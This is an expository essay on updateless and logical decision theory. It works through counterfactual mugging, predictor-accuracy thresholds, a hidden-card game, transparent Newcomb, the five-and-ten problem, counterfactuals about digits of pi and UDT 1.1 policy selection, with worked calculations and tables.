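*Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) describes the best-known problem of this kind. Omega, a predictor that never errs and never lies, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails. You hadn't heard of the game before the toss, and you will never meet Omega again.

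Paying seems absurd at this point, because the $10,000 is out of reach whatever you do. Before the toss it would have looked like an excellent arrangement. An agent that would pay after tails can expect

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

and an agent that would refuse can expect nothing.

If you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract before the toss, agreeing to forfeit $1,000 if you refused to pay. Both branches could then have depended on the contract in the ordinary causal way. Nesov rules this out by having Omega explain the game only after the coin has landed. Both branches can then depend only on how you make decisions, which was in place before the toss and which Omega can examine.

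A lottery example from the discussion of *Counterfactual Mugging* shows what is unusual about Omega's prize. A company is selling tickets at $100 each for a prize of $10,000, and only two remain. While you are out, your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Should you pay him back? The stakes and odds are the same as in Omega's game, and several people in the discussion thought that you should. But one of them pointed out that the two outcomes aren't linked as they are in the mugging. If the ticket had won, Bob would presumably have given you the winnings without considering whether you would have repaid him for a losing one. In Omega's game, the prize after heads depends on whether you would have paid after tails.

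This dependence doesn't settle whether to pay. Someone who keeps the $100 because the coin has already landed can agree that the prize after heads would have depended on A(tails), but deny that this gives them a reason to pay now. One commenter who favoured paying asked readers to imagine that the coin had landed the other way, and that Omega apologised and said it would have given them $10,000 if its simulation of them hadn't refused to pay. The commenter argued that they would then certainly wish they were the sort of person who pays. Another replied that there was no longer an even chance of anything, because the coin had landed. Both descriptions are accurate, and the two sides disagree about which should guide the choice.

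### How good the predictor has to be

Nesov's Omega is always right, but the case for paying also holds for a much less accurate predictor. Suppose Omega predicts correctly with probability q, regardless of whether the agent would pay or refuse.

An agent that would pay loses $100 after tails. After heads, it receives $10,000 if Omega correctly expects it to pay. In dollars, its average result is

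½ × 10,000q − ½ × 100 = 5,000q − 50.

An agent that would refuse loses nothing after tails. After heads, it receives the prize only if Omega wrongly expects it to pay, so its average is

½ × 10,000(1 − q) = 5,000 − 5,000q.

Paying does better when 5,000q − 50 > 5,000 − 5,000q, which simplifies to q > 0.505.

| Omega's accuracy, q | Average for an agent that would pay | Average for an agent that would refuse |
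|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2,450 | $2,500 |
| 0.505 | $2,475 | $2,475 |
| 0.6 | $2,950 | $2,000 |
| 0.9 | $4,450 | $500 |
| 1 | $4,950 | $0 |

The threshold is close to 50% because the prize is a hundred times the payment. For a payment c and a prize B, the threshold is ½ + c/(2B). If the prize were $200, Omega would have to be right more than 75% of the time.

Omega's two kinds of error don't have to be equally common either. Suppose it expects payment from 90% of the people who would pay and from 88% of those who would refuse. It is a very poor judge of individuals, but payers still average $4,450 and refusers $4,400. Paying has the higher average only if the gap between the two percentages is greater than c/B, which is one percentage point here. If there is no gap, the prize doesn't depend on A(tails), and paying just costs $100.

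Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent fully controls exact copies of itself and has less control over rougher models as their correlation with the agent weakens. They ask how this would work. For the mugging, the gap between the two percentages is a reasonable measure of this control, as long as it arises from the agent's decision. If Omega judged people by their age, and older people happened to pay more often, the same gap would appear in the records. But deciding to pay wouldn't make anyone older, so it wouldn't make the prize more likely.

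### From crossing to joint dependence

The prize already breaks the rule of the event tree, because whether Omega hands over the money depends on what the agent would do after tails, even though the path back from the prize runs through heads. This is still not joint dependence, because the prize depends on only one of the agent's outputs. The agent makes no decision after heads, so there is no A(heads) for the prize to depend on.

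A small change makes the outcome depend jointly on what the agent would do after each coin result. Suppose Omega asks the agent for $100 however the coin lands, then gives it $10,000 if it would have paid after the other result. The table shows the agent's total gain or loss.

| After heads, the agent would | After tails, the agent would | Total if the coin lands heads | Total if the coin lands tails |
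|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay | Refuse | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Refuse | Pay | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse | Refuse | $0 | $0 |

Let h be 1 if the agent would pay after heads and 0 if it would refuse, and let t be the same for tails. If the coin lands heads, the agent's total is 10,000t − 100h. Changing either h or t alone changes the total, so it lies in the common logical future of heads and tails. The agent's payment after heads affects the total directly, because the money leaves its wallet. Its output for tails affects the total through Omega's query, in which Omega evaluates A on tails. The agent can observe this total, unlike an individual treatment effect.

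In this version, the two outputs contribute separately to a sum, so we can say how much each one adds without knowing the other. Many joint events can't be divided this way.

### The hidden card

Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game in which the effect of an agent's output in one situation depends on its output in the other. Alice receives a card that is high or low with equal chance, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is, so she wants p to be low. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high. If Alice starts with a dollar, she ends with 100(1 − p²) cents, which we can treat as a score out of 100.

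Bob does best by being honest. If he really thinks that the card is high with probability b, stating p costs him an average of

(1 − b)p² + b(1 − p)² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b),

which is smallest when p = b.

Alice will play only once, and her card is low. Bob is good at working out how she thinks, but he can't see her face. If she shows the card, he answers 0 and she scores 100, the best possible result. But if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob can infer that any card she doesn't show is high. With a high card she would then score 0, whether she showed it or not. If she never shows her card, Bob learns nothing from her silence, so he answers ½ and she scores 75 whichever card she has.

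Alice could also compromise by showing low cards only some of the time. Suppose that she always hides a high card and shows a low one with probability r. She is then silent with a high card half the time, and silent with a low card in a further ½(1 − r) of deals. Bob's answer to silence is the share of silent deals in which the card is high:

p = ½ ÷ [½ + ½(1 − r)] = 1/(2 − r).

Alice is silent in (2 − r)/2 of all deals and loses 100p² points each time. When she shows a low card, she loses nothing. Her average score is therefore

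100 × [1 − (2 − r)/2 × 1/(2 − r)²] = 100 × [1 − 1/(2(2 − r))].

| Chance of showing a low card, r | Bob's answer to silence | Score when silent | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 75 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 55.6 | 66.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50 |

The average falls as r rises, for a reason that applies to any policy. If Bob understands Alice's policy, his answers must average ½ over many deals, because half the cards are high. Alice can therefore change how much his answers vary, but she can't make him lean towards "low" on average. Since her loss is p² dollars, it averages exactly ¼ plus the variance of Bob's answers, so her best policy is to tell him nothing.

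Bob's answer to silence is the event in the common logical future. If Alice follows a fixed rule for each card, there are four possibilities:

| With a high card, Alice would | With a low card, Alice would | Bob's answer to silence |
|---|---|---|
| Hide it | Hide it | ½ |
| Hide it | Show it | 1 |
| Show it | Hide it | 0 |
| Show it | Show it | Undefined, because she is never silent |

If Alice hides both cards, Bob answers ½. His answer rises to 1 if we change only what she would do with a low card, and falls to 0 if we change only what she would do with a high card. Although Alice holds only one card, Bob has to consider both situations to work out his single answer. We can't say how much her output for one card contributes on its own, because Bob interprets each output in light of the other.

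Demski and Garrabrant call this game equivalent to counterfactual mugging. The equivalence is clear if we assume that Alice would hide a high card. With a low card, she scores 25 points less by hiding it than by showing it, but hiding it lets her score 75 instead of 0 when the card is high. She accepts a small loss in one branch for a larger gain in the other, as the person who pays Omega does. Without that assumption, her choice with a high card also matters, and the game depends on both choices jointly, unlike Nesov's version of the mugging.

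The card game also avoids a common suspicion about the mugging, that a stranger who asks for money and talks about a coin is probably playing a trick. Bob is only trying to guess Alice's card, not testing her or offering her a deal, and the branches are linked because she wants to keep the card secret. Companies face the same problem when journalists ask about a merger. If a company denies every false rumour and refuses to comment on the true ones, "no comment" will soon mean yes. To keep the phrase uninformative, the company must also refuse to comment on false rumours, even when denying them would help.

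Bob needs some insight into Alice's policy. If he answered ½ to every silence, she could show her low cards and average 87.5. To see how much insight is enough, suppose he would answer silence with ½ if her policy were to hide both cards, and with P if it were to show only low cards. If she hides both, she loses 25 points on average. If she shows low cards, she loses nothing when the card is low and 100P² when it is high, which averages 50P². Hiding both is better only if P² is greater than ½, so P has to be above about 0.71. The mugging needed a predictor only slightly better than chance because the prize was enormous compared with the payment. Here the possible gain is only three times the loss, so a moderately good reader of Alice may not be good enough.

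### Queries about situations that never occur

Alice could easily have received the other card, but some predictors consider situations that never had any chance of occurring. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* proposed No-mega, which is just as reliable as Omega and gives you $10,000 if you would have refused Omega's request. No-mega doesn't ask you for anything or offer you a choice. Omega may not exist in No-mega's world, but how you would have answered Omega still decides whether you receive the money.

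Suppose a box contains No-mega with probability n and Omega otherwise. An agent that would pay Omega can expect $4,950 × (1 − n), and one that would refuse can expect $10,000 × n. Paying is better when n is below about 33%. One participant in the discussion had assumed that his answer to Omega could matter only in worlds where Omega exists. He withdrew this assumption after realizing that what he would do in a situation can affect the world even if the situation never happens.

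The No-mega example also shows why a query has to specify the observation exactly. In the original proposal, No-mega asks what you would have done if you had never met No-mega. Someone replied that a person who knew about No-mega might well answer Omega differently. "Omega asks for $100" and "Omega asks for $100, and No-mega may be watching" are different observations, and an agent can pay in the first case and refuse in the second. Since No-mega asks only about the first case, an agent that pays there gains nothing from refusing in the second.

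Transparent Newcomb, which is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent, is harder because the agent's choice in a situation can make that situation impossible. In the version that *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* discusses, a perfect predictor puts the million in its box if and only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing that box full, would take it alone. If the agent would instead take both boxes, the predictor has to leave the box empty. The predictor's decision then depends on what the agent would do in front of a full box, even though no consistent world contains this agent, this predictor and a full box.

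Reading the predictor's rule as an ordinary statement about the world can lead to a contradiction. Suppose the box is full if and only if the conditional "if the agent sees a full box, it takes one box" is true, and the agent would take both boxes on seeing a full one. If the box is empty, the conditional is true because its "if" part is false, so the rule requires a full box. If the box is full, the agent takes both boxes, which makes the conditional false, so the rule requires an empty box. The problem therefore has no consistent outcome for this agent.

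*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* replies that the predictor simulates the agent's response to an input that represents the inconsistent situation, so nobody has to place the agent in front of a full box. Similarly, an engineer can test a lift's control program by feeding it a reading of −200 kilograms. No load could weigh that, but the program still responds, and the engineer may refuse to approve the lift because of that response. A(full) is likewise the agent program's output on a description of a full box, and a program can have an output for an input it will never receive in use.

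With this reading, each kind of agent has a definite result:

| A(full) | A(empty) | Box | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one or both | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take both | Empty | $1,000 |
| Take both | Take one | Empty | $0 |

The contents of the box depend on A(full) alone. The money the agent takes home depends on both outputs, because A(empty) matters whenever A(full) is "take both". The amount is therefore in the common logical future of seeing the box full and seeing it empty, although one of those situations is impossible for any given agent.

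One might object that the query does create the situation, since a simulated agent sees a simulated full box, and that an agent that sees the million should therefore suspect that it is the simulation. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* answers that the predictor may be able to work out the action by general reasoning, without a complete simulation. If so, as in Agent Simulates Predictor, nothing in the world need ever experience seeing the full box.

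*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* also considers making the problem consistent by erasing the knowledge that the box is full and comparing the agents that might be facing the choice. Agents that take one box see the million and receive it, while agents that take both see an empty box and receive $1,000. This comparison still depends on the impossible situation, because we can't say that agents of the second kind see an empty box until we know what the predictor expects them to do with a full one. The source acknowledges this and introduces the query on an inconsistent input to deal with it.

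Someone still has to decide what the input contains. If the description says that the predictor is perfect, an agent that knows it always takes both boxes could notice that the description can't be true. Its output might then reflect how its program handles contradictions, and reveal little about what it does when it sees a million dollars. The designer of the problem can avoid this ambiguity by writing out a program's input in full, but no such list of inputs exists for a person, so a predictor has to judge which features of the imagined situation the person would respond to.

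### When the predictor announces its prediction

Demski and Garrabrant point out that when a predictor tells an agent its prediction, it matters how the agent would respond to each prediction it might hear. Suppose an accurate predictor is going to announce whether the agent will go left or right. An announcement comes true only if the agent acts as predicted after hearing it, so the predictor needs to know what the agent would do after hearing "left" and after hearing "right" before it announces either.

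| If told "left", the agent goes | If told "right", the agent goes | Announcements that would come true |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | Either |
| Left | Left | "Left" only |
| Right | Right | "Right" only |
| Right | Left | Neither |

The agent will hear at most one announcement, but the list in the last column depends on how it would respond to each of the two. If the agent always does the opposite of what it hears, an accurate predictor must stay silent. The predictor is silent because of how the agent would respond to the two announcements, even though the agent never hears either of them.

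An agent that always does what the predictor says is in a weaker position. Either announcement would come true, so the predictor can steer the agent by choosing which one to make. But an accurate predictor can only make announcements that the agent's responses would make true. If the agent prefers to go left and would do so whatever it heard, the predictor can only announce "left".

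## Which kinds of alternatives can share a logical future?

An accurate predictor can use both what an agent would do after hearing "left" and what it would do after hearing "right", because both are facts about the same agent. But no agent goes both left and right after hearing "left", so no predictor can use both of those responses. People use "counterfactual" for changes to what an agent observes, to what it does in response, and to the answer to a mathematical question. The table shows whether one event can depend on both alternatives in each case.

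| What changes | Example | Can one event depend on both alternatives? |
|---|---|---|
| The observation | What the agent does after heads, and what it does after tails | Yes, because the agent has an output for each |
| The action, with the observation fixed | The agent pays after tails, or refuses after tails | No, because A(tails) has only one value |
| The answer to a mathematical question | A digit of pi is even, or the same digit is odd | Not directly, because only one answer is consistent, although an agent can have a response to being told either |

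### Different observations

The security guard's job offer and Bob's answer to silence both depend on alternatives of this kind. These alternatives involve no contradiction, because nobody has to suppose that both observations occur.

The Arbital article *Updateless decision theories* uses this kind of alternative to describe which problems are a fair test of a decision theory. In a fair test of an updateless theory, the payoff may depend on how the agent would behave given any sensory input, whereas for a theory that updates on what the agent sees, it may depend only on behaviour given the inputs the agent actually received. Counterfactual mugging is therefore a fair test of an updateless theory but not of one that updates, because an agent that wins the $10,000 after heads wins it for what it would have done after tails.

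### Different actions on the same observation

If A(tails) is "pay", no event can also receive "refuse" from A(tails), because running the program again gives the same answer. This also holds for an agent that decides by rolling a die, because the roll is another input. If the agent pays on a six and refuses on a one, those are its outputs for two different observations.

While deliberating, an agent has to compare actions, including those it won't take. This is easy if the environment is a function that takes the action as an argument. Suppose an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and U(x) is the payoff from taking the note worth x. The agent works out that U(5) = 5 and U(10) = 10, and takes the $10. Its choice depends on both results, just as a chess player's move can depend on two imagined games. But these results are outputs of U for two different inputs, not two outputs of the agent's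 function A for the same observation.

The method breaks down when the environment contains the agent, because U then has no input for an action. *Embedded Agency*, by Demski and Garrabrant, illustrates this with the *five-and-ten problem*. The agent in that paper looks for a proof of any pair of payoffs that makes the $5 note the better choice. The simplified agent below looks for a proof of just one such pair. S is the statement "if A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 0".

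```
U():  if A() = 5:       return 5
      if A() = 10:      return 10

A():  if PA proves S:   return 5
      otherwise:        return 10
```

The agent takes $5 only if it finds a proof that the $10 note would leave it with nothing. This seems safe, because anyone who reads U can see that the $10 note is worth $10. Yet the agent takes the $5:

1. Suppose that S has a proof. The agent finds it and takes $5.
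2. It receives $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It doesn't take $10, so the second half is true as well, simply because its condition is false.
4. S is therefore true if it has a proof. PA can follow this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem PA proves S.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes $5.

The statement that taking $10 would yield nothing is a *spurious counterfactual*. The statement PA has proved is true because the agent doesn't take the $10, and the agent doesn't take the $10 because it has proved the statement. The mistake is to treat this kind of "if" statement as a description of what taking the $10 would have yielded.

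Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* shows that a spurious counterfactual can also arise without Löb's theorem. Their procedure starts with the best possible outcome and works down. For each outcome, it looks for a PA proof that one of the actions leads there, and it recommends the first action for which it finds one. They applied it to an agent that always chooses Low, in an environment where High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1. PA can prove that this agent never chooses Med, so it can also prove that if the agent chooses Med, the outcome is 3. If the procedure checks Med before High, it recommends Med.

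The procedure does better when an agent uses it to choose its own action. Soares and Fallenstein credit the argument for this to Benson-Tilsen. Suppose PA could prove that the agent won't take some action. PA could then also prove that this action leads to the best outcome on the list, so the agent would have to take either that action, which contradicts what PA proved, or another action that provably leads to the best outcome. So either the agent gets the best outcome, or PA can't rule out any of its actions, in which case the proofs the agent finds describe genuine consequences. With the two banknotes, such an agent takes the $10 because it looks for a way to get $10 first, and the definition of U provides a very short proof.

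This procedure answers the five-and-ten problem well, but it needs an imaginary device that can tell whether a proof exists. It can't handle environments that involve chance, and it may miss the best action if PA is too weak to prove what that action leads to. Soares and Fallenstein were also troubled that it gives wrong answers about other agents, even in simple cases.

Using probabilities instead of proofs leads to a similar difficulty. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers an agent that calculates what to expect given that it takes a certain action. If the agent is deterministic and its model of the world is accurate enough, every action except one has probability zero, and expectations conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined. Adding a little uncertainty makes them defined but not necessarily useful. Suppose the agent almost always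 takes the worse of two actions, and would take the better one only if a cosmic ray disturbed its circuits. Given that it takes the better action, it should expect to be damaged and to have to pay for a reset. It may therefore reject the better action because of the effects of the cosmic ray rather than those of the action itself.

Once we know an agent's program, "the agent takes the $10" is a mathematical statement, and it is false if the agent won't take the $10. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* asks whether a method for reasoning sensibly about untaken actions would also help an agent set aside mathematical facts it has learned. As a somewhat plausible substitute for setting those facts aside, it proposes using a set of hypothetical axioms to work out how well the agent would have done with another strategy. This assumes we already know how to choose those axioms, a difficulty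 that is easier to see with digits of pi.

### A digit of pi as the coin

People reason about what would follow if a false mathematical claim were true. Soares and Fallenstein call such suppositions counterpossibles, and give the example of what would happen to internet security if P equalled NP. Roughly, any problem whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve, so much of the encryption that protects online traffic would fail. This prediction seems sensible now, and presumably would still seem sensible if someone proved that P does not equal NP.

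Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces the coin in his earlier problem with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. An even digit counts as tails and an odd digit as heads. Omega has found that the digit is 8, so it asks you for the $100. Nesov wanted to undermine the intuition that a coin could land either way but a mathematical truth could not have been different.

The next digit, the 10,001st, is 5, so in a game about that digit Omega doesn't ask for money and has to decide whether to award the prize. Suppose your policy is to calculate the digit, pay if it is odd and refuse if it is even. If Omega runs your program with a request for $100, the program calculates that the digit is odd and pays, so you win the prize. If the game had been about an even digit, your program would have refused to pay. You would win whenever the digit was odd and never actually pay.

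Omega prevents this by editing your program before running it. It replaces the test of the digit with the answer that the test would have given if the digit were even:

```
your policy:        if the 10,001st digit of pi is odd:   pay
the edited policy:  if false:                             pay
```

The edited program doesn't pay, so you get nothing. Nesov pointed out that the edit creates no contradiction, because Omega replaces the calculation of pi with a fixed value rather than making a correct calculation produce a wrong answer. The result is a different but valid program. The prize therefore depends on an ordinary fact about what a program closely related to yours would do.

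A program that responds to a coin has an input for the result, and Omega can change that input alone. Similarly, if Omega chose at random which digit to ask about, it could replace 10,001 with 10,000 without altering any mathematics. When the digit is fixed in advance, it is harder to know what to edit, because the calculation might be spread through the program in a form nobody would recognise. Nesov answered that the meaning of the question determines which part of the program matters, because when we talk about what you would do if the digit were even, we are already talking about the part that works out whether the digit is even.

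One commenter asked whether you should also pay if Omega used the number 0 instead of the digit of pi, and how anyone could work out what you would do if 0 were odd. The commenter concluded that there is no objective answer, even for the digit of pi, and that the result depends on how Omega's program works. An agent that knew the details could rewrite itself so that Omega reached whatever conclusion the agent wanted. Nesov replied that it is harder to change whether 1 is even because so much else depends on it, but he regarded this as a difference of degree.

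Another commenter asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. With the method taught at school, the answer is 38, because the units come to 8 and the tens to 3. But a computer that multiplies in binary never uses the fact that 3 × 3 is 9, so it would still answer 39. Nesov replied, "Which 3*3?", because he thinks the supposition has meaning only once someone specifies where the fact enters a particular calculation. This makes the supposition usable, but two programs that give the same results for every multiplication can then give different results when one product is supposed to be different.

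### Telling the agent the answer

The commenter who denied that there is an objective answer about what would happen if the 10,001st digit were even accepted that there is one about what would happen if the agent were told that it is even. We can find that answer by running the agent's program on that message. The program also has an output for the message that the digit is odd. Only one of the messages can be true, but the program can take either as input, so an event can depend on both outputs, just as with heads and tails.

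However, an agent that receives a false message might check it. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* considers an agent that will later be able to calculate the digit itself. In a discussion of it, one participant argued that the mugging is well defined only if the agent doesn't check, because then Omega can lie to it. An agent that checks will discover that the digit is odd, so we can't ask what it would do after verifying that the digit is even. We could suppose that its check went wrong, but then we would be asking what it does when its own mind is faulty. The agent might also take the false message as a sign that it is inside Omega's simulation, and decide accordingly.

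A variant of the problem avoids both lying and editing by having Omega make its prediction while the digit is still out of reach. At first nobody can calculate the digit, and later everybody can. At the start, Omega estimates the probability q that the agent will pay $1 if the digit turns out to be odd. When the digit is known, Omega gives the agent $10 with probability q if it is even, and asks for $1 if it is odd. Someone who treats the two answers as equally likely at the start expects an agent that would pay to average

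½ × $10q − ½ × $1 = $5q − $0.50,

which is $4.50 if Omega is certain that it would pay. An agent that Omega expects to refuse averages nothing.

If the digit is even, the chance of a prize still depends on what the agent would have done on learning that it was odd. Omega makes its estimate while it doesn't know whether the digit is even or odd, so it never has to work out what would follow if an even digit were odd. This is the clearest way to use a mathematical question in place of the coin, but it applies only to questions that nobody can answer when Omega makes its prediction.

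If Omega already knows the digit, it could instead compare proofs. Suppose the millionth digit is odd and the agent's program tells it to pay if the digit is even. "If the digit is even, the agent pays" follows quickly from the program. "If the digit is even, the agent refuses" is also provable, since its condition is false, but the proof requires a long calculation of pi. A participant in the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggested that Omega should believe the statement with the shorter proof. Another asked what would happen if the digit's parity had a very short proof. The agent could then lose the prize because of a fact about pi that has nothing to do with its behaviour. Proof length also gave the wrong answer about the agent whose payoff depended on the consistency of arithmetic, so it isn't a reliable general rule.

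*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* considers grading mathematical theories by how close they come to being consistent. A theory's quality is the probability that it passes a randomly chosen consistency test, and a statement's quality is that of the best theory containing it. Fully consistent theories have a quality of 1. Suppose again that the digit is odd. The best theories contain the correct digit, and therefore contain both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses". Both statements have a quality of 1, so Omega learns nothing. Omega could instead compare "the digit is even and the agent pays" with "the digit is even and the agent refuses", but the answer would then depend on how likely each consistency test is to be chosen.

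### How much mathematics has to change

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, concluded from his work with Demski that a fully satisfactory way of being updateless seems unlikely to exist. Part of the difficulty is that a false report about a digit is harder to sustain than one about a coin toss. We can give an agent's program a different report of a coin toss and observe its response, and the situation we describe is consistent. But if we tell the agent that an odd digit is even, it may work out the digit for itself. To maintain the deception, Omega would have to alter that calculation too, and Soto knew of no principled way to identify which part of the agent's thinking to alter.

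One reply is that some part of the agent's thinking must work out the digit, so there must be something to alter. This is convincing if the program has a single procedure for calculating pi, but many reasoners don't. Among the programs that place bets in a logical inductor, some may calculate pi by a textbook method, some by random sampling, and some by computing on encrypted numbers. Others may check their own work and report an error if anyone has tampered with it. To make all of them agree on a false digit, Omega would also have to change other results that these methods rely on, and then the results connected with those.

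If Omega changes only the calculations it can recognise, its test may wrongly reward agents for how they calculate rather than for the rule they follow. Suppose a binary digit of pi is 1, and Omega gives a prize to any agent that would have paid if the digit were 0. Two inductors follow the same rule. They agree to pay only when they are confident that the digit is 1, since the promise then costs them nothing. Omega edits both to make the digit appear to be 0. The first inductor calculates pi in ways that Omega doesn't recognise, so it still believes the digit is 1, agrees to pay and wins the prize. The second uses methods that Omega recognises, so it comes to believe the digit is 0, refuses and gets nothing.

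Soto was also interested in whether we could pick out an impossible world that would remain stable under more and more computation. A reasoner that has done little work can suppose that the 10,001st digit is even and find that nothing else it knows conflicts with this. Once it calculates the digit and gets 5, it can derive any statement from the contradiction. To keep the supposition, someone has to decide which other results should change along with the digit, and every further calculation may require another decision. A coin toss doesn't have this problem, because we will never derive a contradiction from supposing that the coin landed the other way, however much we calculate.

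### Three agents and one digit

We can avoid some of these difficulties by considering what someone doesn't yet know instead of a world with different mathematics. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* favours this approach because it sees logical counterfactuals as more about our knowledge of the world than about the world itself. For example, a person who hasn't tried to factorise 3,871 can suppose that it is prime and infer that its square has exactly three divisors. Once they find that 3,871 = 7 × 7 × 79, they can no longer treat it as possibly prime.

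Nesov has described how the supposition might still matter to someone who knows the answer. Agent O knows that the 100th digit of pi is odd, agent E believes that it is even, and agent U doesn't know. Nesov imagines them negotiating a policy they could all follow. O has no direct reason to consider E, because no sane agent could know that the digit is even. But U has to consider E, because for all U knows, E is right. O has reason to consider U, since U is a possible agent and may be O before it did the calculation. E's interests therefore matter to O only through U, and only as U understands them.

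In the version of the mugging where Omega asks for $100 if the digit is odd, Omega would ask O to pay, and E would receive the $10,000. U thinks odd and even are equally likely, so it values a policy of paying at $4,950 and would like both O and E to follow it. If O pays, it does so because of its agreement with U. This reasoning doesn't require saying what would be true if the 100th digit were even, since U's expectations about E are only the beliefs of someone who hasn't finished a calculation.

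We still have to decide exactly what U knows. According to *Two Types of Updatelessness*, an agent in a mugging that uses a mathematical coin has to set aside enough of its mathematical knowledge to be willing to pay, but keep enough to understand the problem, or it might do something random. U must therefore be unable to work out the digit but able to work out what Omega will do with it. This is easy to arrange for the 100th digit of pi, because Omega's rule is much simpler than calculating the digit. It would be much harder if understanding the rule required the same mathematics as finding the digit.

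### An unreliable calculator

Mathematical facts and observations can be hard to tell apart. A participant in the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* imagined a safe containing an ordinary fact about the world, with a combination you can find by solving a mathematical problem. Not knowing what is in the safe feels just like not knowing the solution. Nesov's calculator example combines ignorance of mathematics and ignorance of the world more directly.

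You are taking a test that asks whether the value of a complicated formula is even or odd. You can't work it out yourself and have no reason to expect one answer more than the other. Your calculator is right 99% of the time, and its errors are random. It displays "even". Omega asks you to consider the case in which the calculator displayed "odd" for the same formula, and offers to write the answer you choose on the test sheet in that case. Which answer should you choose?

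The argument for "even" is that the formula has the same value in both cases. You have good evidence that this value is even, so if the calculator had displayed "odd", it would almost certainly have been wrong. The argument for "odd" is that anyone who sees the calculator display "odd" should trust it, because it is right 99% of the time.

The choice depends on how we weigh two possibilities in which the calculator displays "odd". Either the formula is even and the calculator is wrong, or the formula is odd and the calculator is right.

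| How we weigh the possibilities | Formula even, display "odd" | Formula odd, display "odd" | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they looked before you used the calculator | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 | 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 | Odd |
| By what you now believe about the formula | 0.99 | 0.01 | Even |
| By what you now believe about the formula, and by how often the calculator would display "odd" in each case | 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 | 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 | Neither |

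The first row is calculated from the position of someone like U, who doesn't yet know the answer. This is the updateless way to decide, and it favours "odd". In the last row the two answers tie, but only because the calculator is equally reliable in both cases. Nesov also considered a version in which you found that the formula was even by a method that fails once in a trillion times, while in the other case you had only an old calculator that is wrong one time in ten. The weights in the last row then become about 0.1 for "even" and less than a trillionth for "odd", so "even" is far better. The updateless answer is still "odd", because before either result was known the weights were 0.05 for "even" and 0.45 for "odd".

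Nesov took this to mean that a proof, too, gives us knowledge only about the situation in which we found it. The conclusion depends on what Omega means by the other case. If Omega changes only the display and keeps the formula and your evidence about it fixed, the value is almost certainly even, and you should tell Omega to write "even". If Omega means all situations in which someone types in such a formula and sees "odd", then in nearly all of them the calculator works and the value is odd.

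## What changes for an agent whose alternative situations feed the same event?

In the calculator problem, we could decide what you should write after seeing "odd" without asking what you would write after seeing "even", and many other choices can be made separately in this way. But when one event depends on what an agent would do in two situations, the best action in one may depend on what the agent would do in the other, so the agent has to choose the two actions together.

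A complete set of such choices is a policy. *9.3 Sequential Decisions*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines a policy as a choice of action for each possible observation. "Always bring the umbrella" and "bring the umbrella only if the forecast is rainy" are both policies.

### Two labels and one prize

Suppose that a fair coin toss gives an agent the label 1 or 2, and that the agent then presses a left or a right button. A predictor has already worked out A(1) and A(2), and the agent gets $10 only if these outputs differ. There are four policies without randomness:

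| A(1) | A(2) | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | $0 |
| Left | Right | $10 |
| Right | Left | $10 |
| Right | Right | $0 |

Changing either output alone always changes the prize, so the prize is in the common logical future of the two labels. We can't say whether "left" is a good response to label 1 until we know A(2).

An agent that ignores its label presses the same button in both situations and gets nothing. If it tosses a fresh coin in each situation, its outputs differ half the time, and it averages $5. More generally, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that it presses left after label 1 and label 2. The chance that its outputs differ is

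p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁).

If p₂ is ½, this equals ½ whatever p₁ is. An agent that would toss a coin after label 2 therefore gains nothing by changing only what it does after label 1. The same is true with the labels swapped, so an agent that would toss a coin after either label has to change both responses to get from $5 to $10.

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, devised the original version of this problem, which uses real copies. Omega tells you that there are now two of you, numbered 1 and 2, and that you are number 1. You and your copy each choose one of two options without talking, and each of you gets $10 if your choices differ. The prize depends on two ordinary events because both choices take place, whereas in the version with the predictor only one does.

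Whether the alternative situations all actually happen doesn't affect which policies win. A contributor to *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, an online discussion, described three problems and argued that they are the same. In the first, two people wake up, one in a red room and the other in a blue room. In the second, one person wakes up in each room on successive days, with no memory of the day before. In the third, a person wakes up in one room while a predictor works out what they would have done in the other, so this is the only version that includes a situation that never happens. Each version pays $100 if the responses to the two colours differ, and "first button in red, second button in blue" wins all of them.

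### From single actions to whole policies

Dai's problem exposed a fault in his own theory. In the original form of updateless decision theory, an agent with label 1 looks for the best output for label 1 alone, by considering what would follow logically from each possible output. To do this, it has to know what pressing left after label 1 would imply about A(2). Dai considered two possibilities:

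1. The outputs always match. Both buttons then bring $0, which can't be right, because there are policies that win.
2. The outputs always differ. Both buttons then bring $10, so the agent has no reason to prefer one and may as well press left. But it would reason in the same way after label 2 and press left again, so it gets nothing.

In the revised theory, UDT 1.1, the agent compares all four policies without considering its label. Two tie for best, and it picks whichever comes first on its list. It then looks up what that policy prescribes for its label. The agent would pick the same policy with either label, so its outputs for the two labels differ, as they should.

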